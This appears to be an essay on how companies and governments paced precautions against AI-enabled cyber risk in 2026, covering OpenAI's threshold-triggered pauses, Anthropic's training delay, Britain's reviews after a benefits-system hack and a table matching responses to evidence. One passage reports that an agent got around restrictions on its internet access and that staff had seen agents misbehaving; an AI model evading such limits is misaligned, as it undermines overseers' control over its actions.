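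The first volume has the opposite bias. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings and 50 come true. Someone who starts from the 50 disasters and looks for early warnings will find one every time, and may conclude that people should always have listened. But a government that had always listened would also have acted on 950 false alarms. That could still be right if acting did little harm. To find out how reliable warnings about AI and security are, someone would have to record them all before anyone knew which would come true.

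### What happened when models crossed a line

OpenAI had set a trigger for action in advance in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous AI abilities. The highest level, Critical, covers models that could attack well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 version called for halting development of such a model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Reuters reported that the company paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI decided Astra had reached the level, and on 3 September it began releasing the model. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities.

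The trigger led OpenAI to act before it was sure, as a buffer should. But the company began releasing the model 27 days after it first raised the alarm, and it judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. Someone who had read the 2025 rule might have expected a longer halt. Limiting access also puts defenders outside the chosen group at a disadvantage, as with Project Glasswing. That still seems reasonable, because OpenAI can widen access later if the precaution proves unnecessary.

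OpenAI's other pauses followed accidents rather than a threshold. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Later that month, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

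These pauses delayed OpenAI, though perhaps not by much, since AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by about 1 December. It is hard to say whether the pauses prevented anything. They would have been more useful before July, when staff had already seen agents misbehaving. A rule written in advance, such as stopping a test whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, would have caused a delay of a few days in May.

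### Pausing without a promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

Nine months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The company is using the extra six weeks to improve its safeguards and protect its models from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

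Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that a company can slow down without having promised to, even eleven days after going public. According to Amodei, as reported in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so six weeks is substantial. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, which it would be unlikely to do just for show.

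But Anthropic itself decided when to delay, for how long and on what conditions, and it could decide differently next time. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have accepted a six-month delay, or what it would have done if a competitor had been about to overtake it. Amodei seems to see the problem, because he wants regulators to have the power to block training or release when the risks are unacceptable. A law like that would apply to competitors too, so a company that obeyed it would lose less ground to them.

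### Britain's reviews

After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham ordered an investigation, an expert review of the department and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The government also promised a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. The Budget had already added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

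Ministers could have ordered the review of all departments earlier, since they had known in January that they would miss their 2030 security target. On 16 November a House of Lords committee called the government's resilience plans outdated, ITPro reports. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Burnham told MPs the NCSC had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is more than six times the monthly average for that period. A rise in noisy attacks can exaggerate the change, but the increase would still have been a reasonable trigger for a review, though nobody had named it as one in advance. A review costs little, so the government could have started one in January at little risk, even if the threat had turned out to be small.

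However, a review does not itself improve security. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but ministers have so far promised only to consider whether it should cover government services such as the one attacked.

The department's own response was faster. LBC's *DWP cyber incident ‘probably an attack’, former UK technology chief says* reports that it took services offline as soon as it found the intrusion, and told claimants they wouldn't lose benefits for missing an obligation because of the shutdown. That promise made the cautious shutdown less harmful to claimants. If the department had been able to isolate one part of its network, it might not have had to shut down so much.

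The United States is harder to classify. Trump has said that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Yet his administration set the three-day deadline for patches and imposed the June restriction, the most drastic government measure among these cases. A government that rejects rules in general may still act suddenly when alarmed, and companies and allies then have no criteria to help them prepare.

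### Matching the response to the evidence

Responses that cost more or are harder to undo should require stronger evidence. The table starts with the responses that require the least evidence.

| Response | Cost | Can people undo it? | Delay before it helps | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, drills, stronger logins | Low | Yes | Weeks | A plausible warning |
| Urgent patches for the few most dangerous flaws | Low, with some risk of outages | Usually | Days | Attackers are using the flaw, or could easily automate its use |
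| Limited release of a new model | Moderate | Yes | None | Tests can't rule out a dangerous ability |
| Taking a public service offline | High for each day | Yes | Minutes | Signs of an intruder whom staff can't confine |
| Delaying a model by weeks | High for the developer | Not the lost time | Weeks, while staff build safeguards | Safeguards aren't ready for the abilities expected |
| Replacing old control systems | Very high | No | Years | Everyday benefits cover much of the cost, or tests show that attackers could cause serious harm |
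| Cutting off foreign users | High, mostly for others | Access yes, trust perhaps not | Days | Attackers would gain an ability they can't get elsewhere |

But a response that takes years has to start while the evidence is still weak. This is most difficult for old control systems, which are expensive and slow to replace. A water utility can partly avoid the problem by listing its weakest systems and choosing replacements now, based on a plausible warning, then waiting to sign the contract until tests show that a model can get from an office network to the pumps.

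By this ranking, OpenAI had enough evidence to limit Astra's release, and Britain had enough to order its review months before it did. The Commerce Department hasn't published enough to justify the June restriction. It could have asked Anthropic to switch off the affected abilities for everyone except known defenders until the safeguards worked again, and set a date for the order to lapse unless the department renewed it.
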